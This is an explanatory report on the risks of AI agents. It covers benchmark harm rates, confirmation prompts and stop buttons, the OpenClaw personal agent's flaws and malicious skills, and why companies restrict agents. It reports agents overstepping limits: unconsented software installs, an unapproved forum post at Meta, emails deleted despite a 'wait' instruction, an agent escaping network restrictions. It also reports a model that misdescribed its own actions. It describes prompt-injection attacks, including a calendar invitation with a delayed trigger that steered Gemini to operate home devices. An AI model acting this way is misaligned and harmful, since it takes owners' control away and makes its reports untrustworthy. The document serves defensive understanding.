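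Ding and colleagues suspected that the small steps hid the purpose of the job. "Type the username" sounds harmless, while "log in to the bank and transfer the money" is more likely to raise suspicion. They took 43 tasks that Sonnet 4.5 had refused when working alone but had carried out as part of the system. It failed 27.9% of them when given the original request again, and 79.1% when given the list of small steps instead. This supports their explanation, though the gap would probably be smaller on a random sample, because they chose tasks on which the two arrangements had behaved differently.

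### What "attack success" means without an attacker

Ding and colleagues call their failure rate an attack success rate. The term is misleading because an attack succeeds when it achieves the attacker's goal, and these tests have no attacker. The researchers have to decide what counts as harm, and people may disagree. For example, a user who asked for a betting guide might say that the agent did its job.

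Counting the worst of three runs also makes less sense when there is no attacker who can keep trying. A user who wants a document forwarded normally asks once, so the failure rate per run is closer to the user's risk.

Like tests that plant an attack in every run, these benchmarks don't measure how often the danger arises in ordinary use. If one errand in 500 contained a hazard and the agent failed 40% of those, 8 errands in every 10,000 would end badly. The one in 500 is an invented figure. A company would have to estimate the real share from its own work, and it could be much higher for a clinic's booking desk than for a team that formats slides. "Harm rate on hazardous tasks" would describe the benchmark scores more accurately than "attack success rate".

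### Going beyond what the user allowed

Suppose a manager asks an agent to make next month's staff rota from a file that no program on her work laptop can open. The agent finds a program online that can open it, accepts the licence terms, installs the program and makes the rota. The manager never agreed to new software on the laptop, and her employer may forbid it.

Mahdy and Rubio-Medrano observed this kind of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which installed software without consent in 100% of their planning tasks. They counted the lack of consent as the security failure, whether or not the software did any harm. The 100% may overstate how often the model does this. Each agent had five tasks with five runs each, so if only one task was about planning, the figure comes from five runs and is compatible with a true rate as low as 48%. The testers also added hints from one run to the next, and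 the model is now several generations old.

More capable models still have this problem. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in internal tests. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), it sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less "lazy" when a task was difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence helps an agent finish its work, but it also makes the agent more likely to do things like install software without permission.

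An incident at Meta in March 2026 shows that an agent's unauthorised action can matter even if the agent only writes something. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, an employee posted a technical question in an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer in the forum. Meta confirmed to Axios that no employee had approved the post.

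Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For nearly two hours, employees could reach sensitive company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, and said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the access.

People can disagree about how much of this to blame on the agent. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question. The spokesperson added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and could have avoided the incident with further checks, according to Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026). Futurism's *Panic Stations* also notes Meta's point that the agent made no technical changes itself. That is true, but the agent gave bad advice and posted it without approval, and a person then trusted it. If the engineer had seen the answer first,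 there would at least have been one more chance to catch the error.

Some damage looks like disobedience but happens because a person set up the agent's access incorrectly. Axios, citing the Financial Times, reports a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, after an agent deleted and recreated a live environment. A person had misconfigured the agent's permissions, so the system allowed the deletion even though nobody wanted it.

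### The limits of confirmation prompts and stop buttons

Both safeguards failed in a widely reported incident in February 2026. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had connected the personal agent OpenClaw to her email. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox it deleted more than 200 emails.

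Yue used her phone to tell the agent to stop, but it didn't. She wrote on X that she had to run to her Mac mini, where the agent was running, "like I was defusing a bomb". *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her post and her admission that trusting the small test had been a "rookie mistake". All the accounts rely on Yue's own posts. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry is more cautious, saying only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails.

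Yue attributed the failure to compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. The large inbox filled the available space, and the summary apparently left out her instruction to wait. The small inbox may never have triggered compaction, in which case weeks of good results on it couldn't have revealed the problem.

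Her confirmation requirement was only a sentence in the conversation. If the harness had blocked every deletion until she approved it, losing the sentence would not have mattered. Her stop commands also appear to have been ordinary messages to the model. Ending the program on the Mac mini worked because it didn't depend on what the model did next.

How much harm a working stop button prevents depends on how fast the agent acts and how soon someone presses it. If an agent performs r actions a minute and a person needs t minutes to notice a mistake and stop it, the agent will perform about r × t actions in that time. An agent that deletes one email a second would delete 120 while its owner spent two minutes trying her phone and then running to the computer. A single action can do the harm if it sends a bank transfer or a resignation letter.

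Companies with professional monitoring can also respond slowly, and a user who has stepped away from the computer is unlikely to do better. Mint describes a separate incident on 20 September 2026, in which an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later.

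Confirmation prompts come before the damage, but frequent prompts take up the time the agent was supposed to save. The errands in *SEAM* take at least 10 to 12 steps, so someone who delegates 20 a day and approves every step faces more than 200 prompts. Most people would soon approve them without reading them. When Liao and colleagues imitated such a user in the test of OpenAI's Operator described earlier, attacks succeeded about four times as often.

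Asking only before the important steps reduces the number of prompts, but the person may not see what makes a step harmful. The last page of the spa booking shows Mei's name and the session. Mei's pregnancy is mentioned on an earlier page that the office worker may never have seen, so the office worker could read the prompt carefully and still approve the booking.

The agent has a similar problem when it checks itself. Zhou and colleagues paused runs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash just before the final click and asked the model whether to proceed. This reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points with thinking turned off and 11.5 with it on. The check worked best when the important fact was in the website's own record. When the model had read the fact in an email several screens earlier, it advised stopping in only 2% to 14% of the harmful cases.

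If an agent running overnight reaches an approval prompt at 1 a.m. and nobody is at the computer, it does nothing more until morning. Users who want the work done therefore have a reason to approve whole classes of action in advance, before they know what the agent will find. The next day they may rely on the agent's report, which can leave out what they needed to know, as the silent bookings in *SEAM* and the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra both showed.

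## What did OpenClaw show about agents on personal machines and connected devices?

OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, is free, open-source software that people install on their own computers and direct by chat message. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. After Anthropic objected that the name sounded like Claude, he renamed it Moltbot and, a few days later, OpenClaw. *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a chronology in the Russian security magazine Xakep, reports that he built it within weeks from AI-written code, with little testing. By February 2026 it had more than 250,000 stars on GitHub, and security researchers were examining it.

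*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which analysed OpenClaw's code as it stood in February, notes that companies often model their own agents on influential open-source projects like this one, or copy the code outright. Its findings therefore also matter to people who never installed OpenClaw.

### How a message travels through OpenClaw

Suppose the owner wants to hear about security flaws in a product he uses, a task described in Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). He messages his agent on Telegram, "Watch my mailbox for security notices about our router and tell me when one arrives."

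Telegram is the channel in this example, but WhatsApp, Signal or Slack would also work. The message goes to the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's computer. The gateway sends the chat history, the available skills and the list of permitted tools to a language model. The model usually runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, but the owner can choose one that runs locally. The gateway then carries out the actions specified in the model's output, as the harness does in any other agent. OpenClaw can operate a browser, but it also runs commands and edits files directly.

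The gateway keeps running after the owner puts his phone away. When a notice about the router arrives a week later, the agent reads it and sends him a message. The model retains nothing between calls, so OpenClaw saves the agent's memory as text files and database entries on the computer. The agent can also use skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts, and nodes, which are other devices the owner has paired with the gateway.

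| Part | What it does | How a stranger's content gets in | Secrets within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Carries messages between the owner and the agent | Group chats, forwarded messages | The logins to the messaging accounts |
| Gateway | Builds the model's input and carries out actions | Tool results such as emails and web pages; direct connections if it has a flaw or faces the internet | Access tokens and the keys to connected services |
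| Model provider | Runs the model that chooses the next action | Everything the gateway sends | The text of the conversation |
| Memory | Keeps notes and past conversations | Notes the agent makes from hostile content | Private history |
| Skills | Tell the agent how to do a job | The skill's author writes them | Any key the agent can read |
| Nodes | Offer a phone's or another computer's functions | Notifications and screens | Photos, location, login codes |

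To control who can give the agent orders, OpenClaw by default holds a request from an unknown sender until the owner approves that sender. But this check applies only to people who send chat messages, and the agent reads much more than chat. Anyone can send an email that looks like a notice about the router, and when the agent reads it, the model receives the stranger's text along with the owner's request.

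Memory can make a prompt injection last longer. If a hostile email gets the agent to save a note that all invoices should also go to a certain address, the agent may retrieve the note in a conversation weeks later, when nobody remembers the email. Deleting the email doesn't delete the note. Because the memory is stored as plain text, the owner can at least open the files and read them.

### Links and websites that took over the gateway

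In January 2026, an attacker could take control of an OpenClaw installation by getting its owner to click one malicious link. The flaw (CVE-2026-25253) was in the Control UI, the web page where the owner manages the gateway. The page accepted any gateway address in the link that opened it and immediately sent the owner's access token there. An attacker could therefore steal the token with a link containing the address of their own server.

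With the token, the attacker could connect to the real gateway, loosen its restrictions and run commands on the computer. OSV's security advisory, *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), explains that even a gateway that accepted connections only from its own machine was vulnerable, because the owner's browser was already on that machine and could connect to the gateway for the attacker. The flaw affected everyone who had signed in to the Control UI on any earlier version.

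The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. Steinberger's fix, which makes the owner confirm any new gateway address, came out in version 2026.1.29 on 30 January, according to The Hacker News (2026). The official record, NIST's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), made the flaw public two days later.

A second flaw, which some outlets confuse with the first, didn't need a special link. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), published on 26 February, reported that any website a developer visited could silently take full control of the agent. In this attack, known as ClawJacked, the site connected to the gateway on the visitor's own computer and guessed passwords until one worked. OpenClaw's maintainers released a patch within 24 hours that tightened the checks on connections from the same machine. TechRadar's *'A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance'* gives the fixed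 version as 2026.2.25, while Techzine gives 2026.2.26, so the later version has the fix by either account.

In both attacks, the attacker gave orders with the owner's authority, so even a model that recognised every prompt injection would have had no reason to refuse.

### Gateways open to the internet

By default, an OpenClaw gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and the project advises people who need remote access to use an encrypted tunnel. Some owners made their gateway reachable from anywhere, often so they could use it away from home. Many rented a server and did not use a tunnel.

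The gateway made this worse by trusting any connection that seemed to come from the same machine. If the owner put it behind a reverse proxy (a program that receives traffic from the internet and passes it on), every visitor seemed to be local. Tenable describes this as a login bypass. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, checked several dozen instances by hand in January and found eight with no protection. On one, according to Xakep, the owner had left exposed the code for linking a new device to his Signal account, so anyone who opened the code on a phone could have read his messages.

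MITRE (2026), an American research organisation that documents attacks on AI systems, dates this discovery to 25 January and counts hundreds of exposed control pages. It reports that the researcher could read the keys to connected applications in the configuration file. He also gained full control of the container in which the agent ran by asking the agent, through its chat window, to use its skills.

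The published counts then rose quickly. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January, found by searching for the title of the control page. On 9 February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the security company SecurityScorecard had found exposed instances at 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries, and that attackers could run commands on 12,812 instances. Three days later, Constantinescu (2026) put SecurityScorecard's figure at over 135,000. The site longform.social gives a Censys count of 63,070 for 31 March.

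These numbers don't form a simple trend. According to longform.social, the two companies used comparable methods but measured different things at different times. The counts are also a poor guide to how many owners an attacker could have robbed, because an instance counts as exposed if its control page can be reached from the internet, even if the page requires a password. O'Reilly's eight open instances are better evidence that some were defenceless, but his sample was too small to generalise to the rest.

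### Malicious skills and readable keys

Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. At the start of February 2026, researchers found 341 malicious skills there, according to a report by the company Koi that was cited by the attack-tracking SANS Internet Storm Center. According to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*, the count passed 800 that month, or roughly 20% of the registry, and the attackers were mainly after one file.

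That file held the owner's keys to connected services in plain text, and every skill could read it. Such a key works like a password for a program, and anyone who has it can read the mail or spend money on the account until the owner cancels the key. If the owner installed a malicious skill to track his calendar, for example, its script could copy the file and send it away without having to break into anything.

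*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites another widely quoted figure, Cisco's finding that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills contained at least one vulnerability. This is a different measure, because a vulnerability may be an honest mistake by the author. The 31,000 skills must also have come from more places than ClawHub, which held only about 4,000 if 800 skills were 20% of that registry.

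A malicious skill can contain a harmful script, which is ordinary malware that a virus scanner may recognise. It can also contain only written instructions that lead the model to do harm with its normal tools, as in Saban's tests on coding agents. A scanner then has no suspicious program to find. Agents may also install skills that their owners didn't choose. *VeriGrey* (2026), a study of automated testing for agents, reports that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub was "Find Skills", which lets an agent browse the registry and add new skills when it needs them.

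OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many virus scanners, check the registry. It also made O'Reilly its security adviser, according to a February post on the personal blog jcmunera. The scanning also creates work for moderators. OpenClaw reports in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that it closed more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub in one month. About 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly flagged.

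Encrypting the keys would stop someone who steals a copy of the disk, but it would do less against a malicious skill. The agent needs the decrypted key to read the mail, and a skill that runs with the agent's privileges can usually access whatever the agent can. Auth0, which sells login services and so has an interest in the answer, argues instead for delegation, in which a separate service keeps the key and gives the agent a narrower permission that expires. The reasoning holds for any vendor's product.

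The project has moved some way in this direction. SecureMac's *The Clawdbot / Moltbot / OpenClaw Fiasco* describes new tools in version 2026.2.26 for keeping keys outside OpenClaw. Later versions replace the key with a reference, which keeps the key out of the model's input and the logs. Version 2.0, from August, can also restrict a protected secret to particular servers, so the gateway should refuse if a hijacked agent tries to send the mail key to a stranger's address. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, notes that the new store for these secrets still doesn't encrypt them on disk.

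### What a patch can and can't fix

Programmers could trace the gateway flaws to specific code. Once the Control UI required confirmation before sending the token, the one-click attack stopped working on every updated computer, whatever link the attacker wrote.

GitHub listed 1,309 security advisories for OpenClaw between 10 January and 30 April, according to the project's post. The maintainers had published 535, almost five a day, and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports that claimed a critical flaw, they published only 14. Steinberger, who wrote the post, complains that many people reported what the software is meant to do as a flaw, for example "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution, an outsider's ability to run programs on a machine). His complaint is reasonable, but he is judging reports about his own project.

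An outside audit is more reassuring about the code. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (September 2026) summarised a review by the security company Trail of Bits. The review confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, and the maintainers fixed all those that needed fixing. Several had a cause typical of agents. OpenClaw checked a permission when a task began, so a long task with many steps could keep access that the owner had since withdrawn.

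Prompt injection can't be fixed by correcting a faulty line of code. If an attacker's email causes the agent to forward the owner's contracts, the gateway has still worked as its programmers intended, because it fetched the email, passed it to the model and carried out the model's request. A developer can train the model to obey such emails less often, but the attacker can keep sending new versions. OpenClaw's documentation from January states that "prompt injection is not solved". It recommends limiting who can message the agent, treating links as hostile and running sensitive tools in a sandbox. These measures reduce how often attacks reach the agent and how much damage a successful one can do.

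The registry can remove a malicious skill as soon as someone recognises it, but each new skill needs its own check, and removing a skill doesn't recover any keys it has already stolen.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites an evaluation of OpenClaw and five related products, including KimiClaw and MaxClaw, with various models. All six had significant vulnerabilities, so OpenClaw's security problems aren't only a result of Steinberger's hasty start. Because the six products share a design, the evaluation doesn't show that every personal agent would do as badly.

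In one of the best-known attacks, described in the paper *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks in February attacking six OpenClaw agents. Steinberger concedes that the attacks produced "ugly failures", but he objects that the researchers gave the agents administrator rights, turned off the guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. A new user's agent doesn't start with administrator rights, but it does run without a sandbox unless the owner turns one on.

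### The present settings and owner

According to the unofficial guide ClawDocs, OpenClaw by default runs commands without asking for approval and runs its tools directly on the owner's computer with the owner's permissions. An agent installed this way can do nearly anything its owner can. These two defaults matter more than most of the patches. Owners can change both, and ClawDocs urges them to turn on approvals before they connect a channel where others can write.

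Version 2.0 did improve the settings around these defaults. The installer now requires a login before it puts a gateway on the network, which should prevent a repeat of January's worst exposures. @IT's *OpenClawが事実上の「2.0」にアップデート、1.6万PRでAIエージェントを「使う」から「育てる」へ*, a Japanese account of the release, adds that owners can confine a session to one folder. They can also approve a repeated action once, and OpenClaw asks again only if the job or the action changes. Before it installs an outside plugin, OpenClaw shows what the plugin can do and where it came from.

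The same release lets several people share an agent, although OpenClaw's design assumes one trusted person per gateway. *Security* (2026), part of OpenClaw's documentation, tells people who don't trust one another to use separate gateways and credentials, and preferably separate computers. The new sharing controls limit who can read or join a conversation, but Help Net Security quotes the developers' warning that they aren't a security boundary. If a family shares an agent connected to the parents' email, anyone who can give the agent instructions may be able to access that email.

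When Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, he said he wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use", which would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely" (Help Net Security, *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI hired him without acquiring OpenClaw. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the project would go to a foundation that OpenAI would support (Mijares Torres, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, 2026).

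That foundation now exists as an American non-profit with paid staff. In *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation*, OpenClaw names the University of Michigan as its largest donor and OpenAI as a major one. Steinberger still makes the final technical decisions, and he also leads a team at OpenAI, which sells its own personal agents. The foundation promises to stay independent, and the open licence would let others continue developing the code if it didn't.

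### What phones and home devices add

A paired phone can give the agent information that a computer often lacks, by sharing its camera, screen, location and notifications with the gateway. A paired computer can also run commands for the gateway. The owner has to approve each pairing, but after that, an attacker who controls the gateway can use the paired device too. Techzine notes that the ClawJacked attacker could list the connected devices and run commands on them.

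Login codes are a good example of why this matters. Many services send a code to the customer's phone so that a stolen password isn't enough. Suppose that within a year an attacker has a 2% chance of getting someone's password and, by unrelated means, a 2% chance of reading their messages. The chance of getting both is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

If one agent can use the saved password and also read the phone's notifications, an attacker who hijacks it gets both the password and the login code. A 2% chance of a hijack is then a 2% chance of losing the account, fifty times the chance if the attacker had to get them separately. These percentages are invented, but whatever the real ones are, the code protects the account only while it stays separate from the password. A hardware key keeps the two login steps separate because the owner has to touch it, which the agent can't do.

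Location data and camera images can also harm someone even if no login leaks, because they can reveal when a home is empty or who is in it. A person who learns of a leak can change their password but not their past locations.

An OpenClaw agent reaches locks, heating and lights through a skill or the web page of a home-automation service, not as nodes in this sense. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair had already shown that a stranger's text could reach such devices through another assistant, Google's Gemini. They sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in it. When he later asked Gemini what was on his calendar, it read the instructions along with the event, even if he hadn't opened the invitation.

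The instructions told Gemini to wait until the user wrote something harmless, such as "thanks", before operating the devices connected to his Google account. In the demonstrations, it switched off lights, opened motorised shutters and turned on a boiler. The delay helped the attack get past Google's protections, because the action no longer came directly after Gemini read the invitation, but seemed to be a response to the user's own message.

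The three researchers had told Google about the problem in February 2025, months before they published. Google said it had seen no sign of criminals using the technique. It added several layers of defence, including filters for injected instructions and more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions. These changes make the published attack less likely to work, as training a model does, but Google had no single line of code it could correct to stop calendar entries from ever steering Gemini again.

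The demonstration shows that a calendar entry can move a physical device, but not how often this kind of attack would succeed against ordinary users today. Planted text also worked against phone agents in the newer MIRAGE tests described earlier, and it didn't have to look realistic. A stranger who can make a message or a review appear on the phone therefore doesn't need to imitate the app well.

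The damage also depends on which devices the agent controls. Turning up the heating for an afternoon wastes some gas, but if the agent unlocks the front door when location data shows that nobody is home, a burglar may get in even if the door is locked again ten minutes later. Owners can greatly reduce this risk by letting the agent check whether the door is locked but not unlock it, which leaves the agent just as useful for most errands.

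### What users got in return

People accepted these risks because OpenClaw did things that other assistants in early 2026 didn't. It remembered conversations for weeks or months, kept working while its owner was away, and answered in the chat app the owner already used. *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks, is mostly a warning, but it grants that the agent can "feel transformative" for an individual.

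Owners often give the agent modest errands, such as watching a mailbox, reminding them of appointments or making their saved web pages searchable by meaning. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* also mentions people who have it scan GitHub and the product-launch site Product Hunt to see whether a business idea already has too many competitors. The foundation claims that millions of people, many of whom had never written code, are building software this way. It also counts 4.5 million new "claws" every week, but counting installations doesn't measure how many people still use them a month later.

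OpenClaw appealed to people partly because it gave them control. The owner can read the agent's memory, change its model and run it without paying OpenClaw's makers. ClawDocs' *Architecture Overview* stresses that all data stays on the owner's disk except what goes to the model. That exception is large because the model provider receives every message unless the owner runs a local model, but some people will still prefer this arrangement to keeping everything in a company's cloud.

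The dangers were also hard for owners to notice. A gateway with a security flaw works the same in normal use as one without, and an agent that has never encountered a prompt injection seems trustworthy. Some owners took precautions, such as running OpenClaw on a separate Mac mini. This protects the files on their main computer but, as Yue's case showed, not the email account they connected to the agent.

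O'Reilly, an adviser to the project, told Infosecurity Magazine in *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* that there is "no perfectly secure set-up" and that he would "by no means" give an OpenClaw agent unrestricted access to his business. By then, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies had warned their staff not to install OpenClaw on office devices, even as thousands of people attended a training session on it in Shenzhen.

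## Why do companies forbid what individuals accept?

Some companies restricted OpenClaw before its one-click flaw became public. On 26 January 2026, Jason Grad, chief executive of Massive, told employees to keep the agent off company hardware and away from work accounts. None of them had installed it yet. Attack of the Fanboy describes his approach to anything that could be harmful as "mitigate first, investigate second".

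### Who restricted what

An executive at Meta gave a sterner warning, which some accounts describe as a company-wide ban. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* (2026), for example, lists Meta with Google and Naver as companies that banned OpenClaw from their networks. Attack of the Fanboy reports only that the executive told a team they could be fired for installing it on their regular work laptops. The executive thought the tool was unpredictable and could cause a privacy breach in an otherwise secure environment. This is evidence of one manager's rule and doesn't show whether Meta had a wider one. Attack of the Fanboy also names Valere, a technology company that works with Johns Hopkins University, among the firms that clamped down quickly.

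The restrictions in South Korea applied to whole companies. Kakao, which runs the country's main chat app, confirmed that it had restricted OpenClaw on its internal network and work devices to protect company information. Seo (2026), in *AI Freely Controls Computers*, reported on 9 February that the internet company Naver and the second-hand marketplace Danggeun had sent employees similar notices. The Asia Business Daily gives the same account. According to Seo, these were the first bans on a specific AI tool that Korean companies had formally announced since early 2025, when many organisations restricted the Chinese model DeepSeek.

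The Chinese restrictions came a month later. Bloomberg's report in The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), cites anonymous sources who said that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. For some employees, the ban included personal phones that used the company's network. One person said it also applied to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required employees to get approval first.

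*China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report. But some of the official concern was public. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* mentions guidelines from the technology ministry's vulnerability database and a central bank warning about AI in finance.

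| Who set the rule | What it covered | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|
| Massive | Company hardware and work accounts | The chief executive's description |
| An executive at Meta | Regular work laptops, for one team | A second-hand account of an unnamed executive |
| Kakao | The internal network and work devices | A statement by the company |
| Naver and Danggeun | Use inside the company | Korean press reports |
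| Chinese agencies, state companies and banks | Office devices and, for some staff, personal phones on the company network | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg |

Analysts had already advised companies to block AI browsers, a more limited kind of agent, such as ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. In December 2025, Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies, told chief information security officers (CISOs) to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*.

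Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons, which include prompt injection, stolen credentials, and mistakes the browser could make without an attacker, such as booking the wrong flights. Gartner also expected that employees would have the browser complete their mandatory security training. It later said that OpenClaw "comes with unacceptable cybersecurity risk", according to The Register's *Clouds rush to deliver OpenClaw-as-a-service offerings*.

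Some of this advice was also for individuals. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) considers OpenClaw unsuitable for a standard personal or enterprise workstation, and recommends running it on a separate machine with its own limited credentials and no sensitive data. Goldman (2026) reports similar advice from an expert who thought the average user might want to stay away for now. Many individuals therefore accept a risk that specialists would advise them to avoid.

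### What the surveys measure

The available surveys mostly cover AI in general, including chatbots that can't click on anything, so they don't show how many companies forbid computer-use agents. The most independent one is a poll of more than 3,400 professionals by ISACA (2026), an association for people who audit and secure computer systems. It found that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier. Another 30% had a limited policy and 25% had none.

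Many organisations therefore have no detailed rules for agents. In the European part of the poll, 82% of organisations had formally permitted AI at work, but fewer than half had a policy governing it, according to Compare the Cloud's *One in three European organisations cannot confirm whether AI-powered attackers have hit* (2026).

Despite the well-publicised bans on agents, companies in general appear to be delegating more to AI. In a survey for Illumio, which sells software that limits what systems can reach, 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said that their organisation now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports that about a quarter of respondents had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval. Similar shares had seen one reach data it shouldn't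 have or start an action nobody had approved.

### One laptop opens other people's systems

Suppose a saleswoman installs a personal agent. On her own computer, it can reach her email, photos and bank account. On her work laptop, it can also open the customer database, the shared drive and the chat channels of every team she belongs to. An attacker who hijacks the agent there gets the access that the company gave her for her job.

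*OpenClaw, the Fastest-Adopted Software Ever, Is Also a Security Blind Spot* (Freestone, 2026) contrasts agents with older kinds of unapproved software. A breach of an unapproved web tool usually exposes only the data employees put into it. An agent connects to the employee's existing email, files and messages, and accumulates what it finds there in its memory. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* gives the example of a developer who connects OpenClaw to Slack, Teams or the sales system Salesforce from a company machine.

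The people who bear the loss may get nothing from the agent. It might save the saleswoman an hour a day, but if it leaks the customer database, her customers have to deal with the fraud that follows. They never agreed to that risk, and neither did her colleagues whose messages are in the shared channels.

Private users can also expose other people, since an inbox contains messages from others, but they seldom have to answer for it as companies do. European data protection law, for example, exempts purely personal or household activity, but a company that keeps the same names and addresses has to protect them and can face claims if it doesn't.

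A company can breach some of its duties without any attack. If an accountant asks an agent to summarise a client's unpublished results, the agent normally sends the text to the model's provider, even though the company may have promised the client not to share it with anyone. Steptoe, a law firm, lists confidentiality breaches, data protection and intellectual property among the legal risks of agents, and suggests that companies consider explicit rules against using unapproved tools for confidential work. A company can also lose legal protection for a trade secret if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep it secret.

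Record-keeping is another such duty. Banks often have to keep their staff's business communications. If a trader directs a personal agent through Telegram, the bank's archive contains neither the instructions nor the replies. British ministers are preparing proposals that could require some organisations to monitor their agents' actions and preserve evidence after an incident, according to LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI*. The proposals still need consultation and parliamentary approval.

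### When the log shows only the employee

A company's systems record an agent's actions as the employee's. If a customer list goes to an outside address, the log may not show whether the employee sent it, the agent misunderstood an instruction, or an attacker hijacked the agent. The company needs to know, because it might dismiss an employee who stole data but not one whose agent read a malicious email. A dishonest employee could also blame the agent, and an innocent one might be unable to prove that the agent was responsible.

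In the Illumio survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems accessed data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. The second ability matters more for an investigation, because an agent that opens the customer database for a legitimate report and then copies the database elsewhere may look normal until the last step.

Slow investigations give a hijacked agent more time to do damage. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports on a survey of 600 CISOs by the security company Trellix, in which 79% said AI made insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. Respondents said they took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. An agent performing one action a minute could perform 900 in those 15 hours.

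In the same survey, 95% of the companies had at least one insider incident in the past year with some link to an AI agent or other autonomous system. That figure doesn't show how many of the incidents were serious. On average, respondents attributed only 28% of incidents to such systems and the rest to carelessness (43%) or deliberate abuse (29%) by employees and other trusted users.

The unclear log also makes the money harder to recover. An insurance policy may cover theft by an outsider but exclude payments made by an authorised employee, and a payment by a hijacked agent looks like the employee's own. Whether the insurer pays depends on the policy's wording and what the company can prove. A contract with the software's maker may not help either. Anthropic, for example, holds the user responsible for what Claude does, and an employee who downloads free software usually gets no promise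 of compensation.

Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at Illumio, told Help Net Security that regulators and courts hold organisations accountable for the actions of the agents they deploy. He said British and Australian financial regulators also expect a named person to be accountable for the outcomes. Illumio sells controls for agents, so he isn't a neutral source on the law, but a company would be unwise to assume that someone else will pay for damage its agents cause.

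The person who writes the rule may be more cautious than the company as a whole should be. In the Trellix survey, 69% of CISOs worried about their own liability. If a CISO permits an agent that saves every employee an hour a week, other departments get most of the benefit, but the CISO has to explain any breach. The saleswoman has the opposite incentive, since she gets the saved hour while her employer bears most of the loss from a breach.

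### Devices the company can't see

A company can inspect its own laptops and remove software from them, but it usually can't do this with an employee's phone or home computer. If the saleswoman reads work email on her own laptop, a personal agent there can read it too, and the company may see only a normal login. A company may not be free to look at everything even on equipment it owns. In the Trellix survey, the most commonly named barrier to detecting insider incidents was privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring, which 46% of respondents named.

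This helps explain why some rules extend beyond office equipment. The Chinese notices that covered personal phones applied to phones on the company's network, where a hijacked agent might be able to reach internal systems. The Korea Times (2025) reports that two Korean telecommunications companies, SK Telecom and LG Uplus, had gone further with DeepSeek, advising staff not to use it even on their personal computers. The companies would have found it hard to check whether anyone followed that advice.

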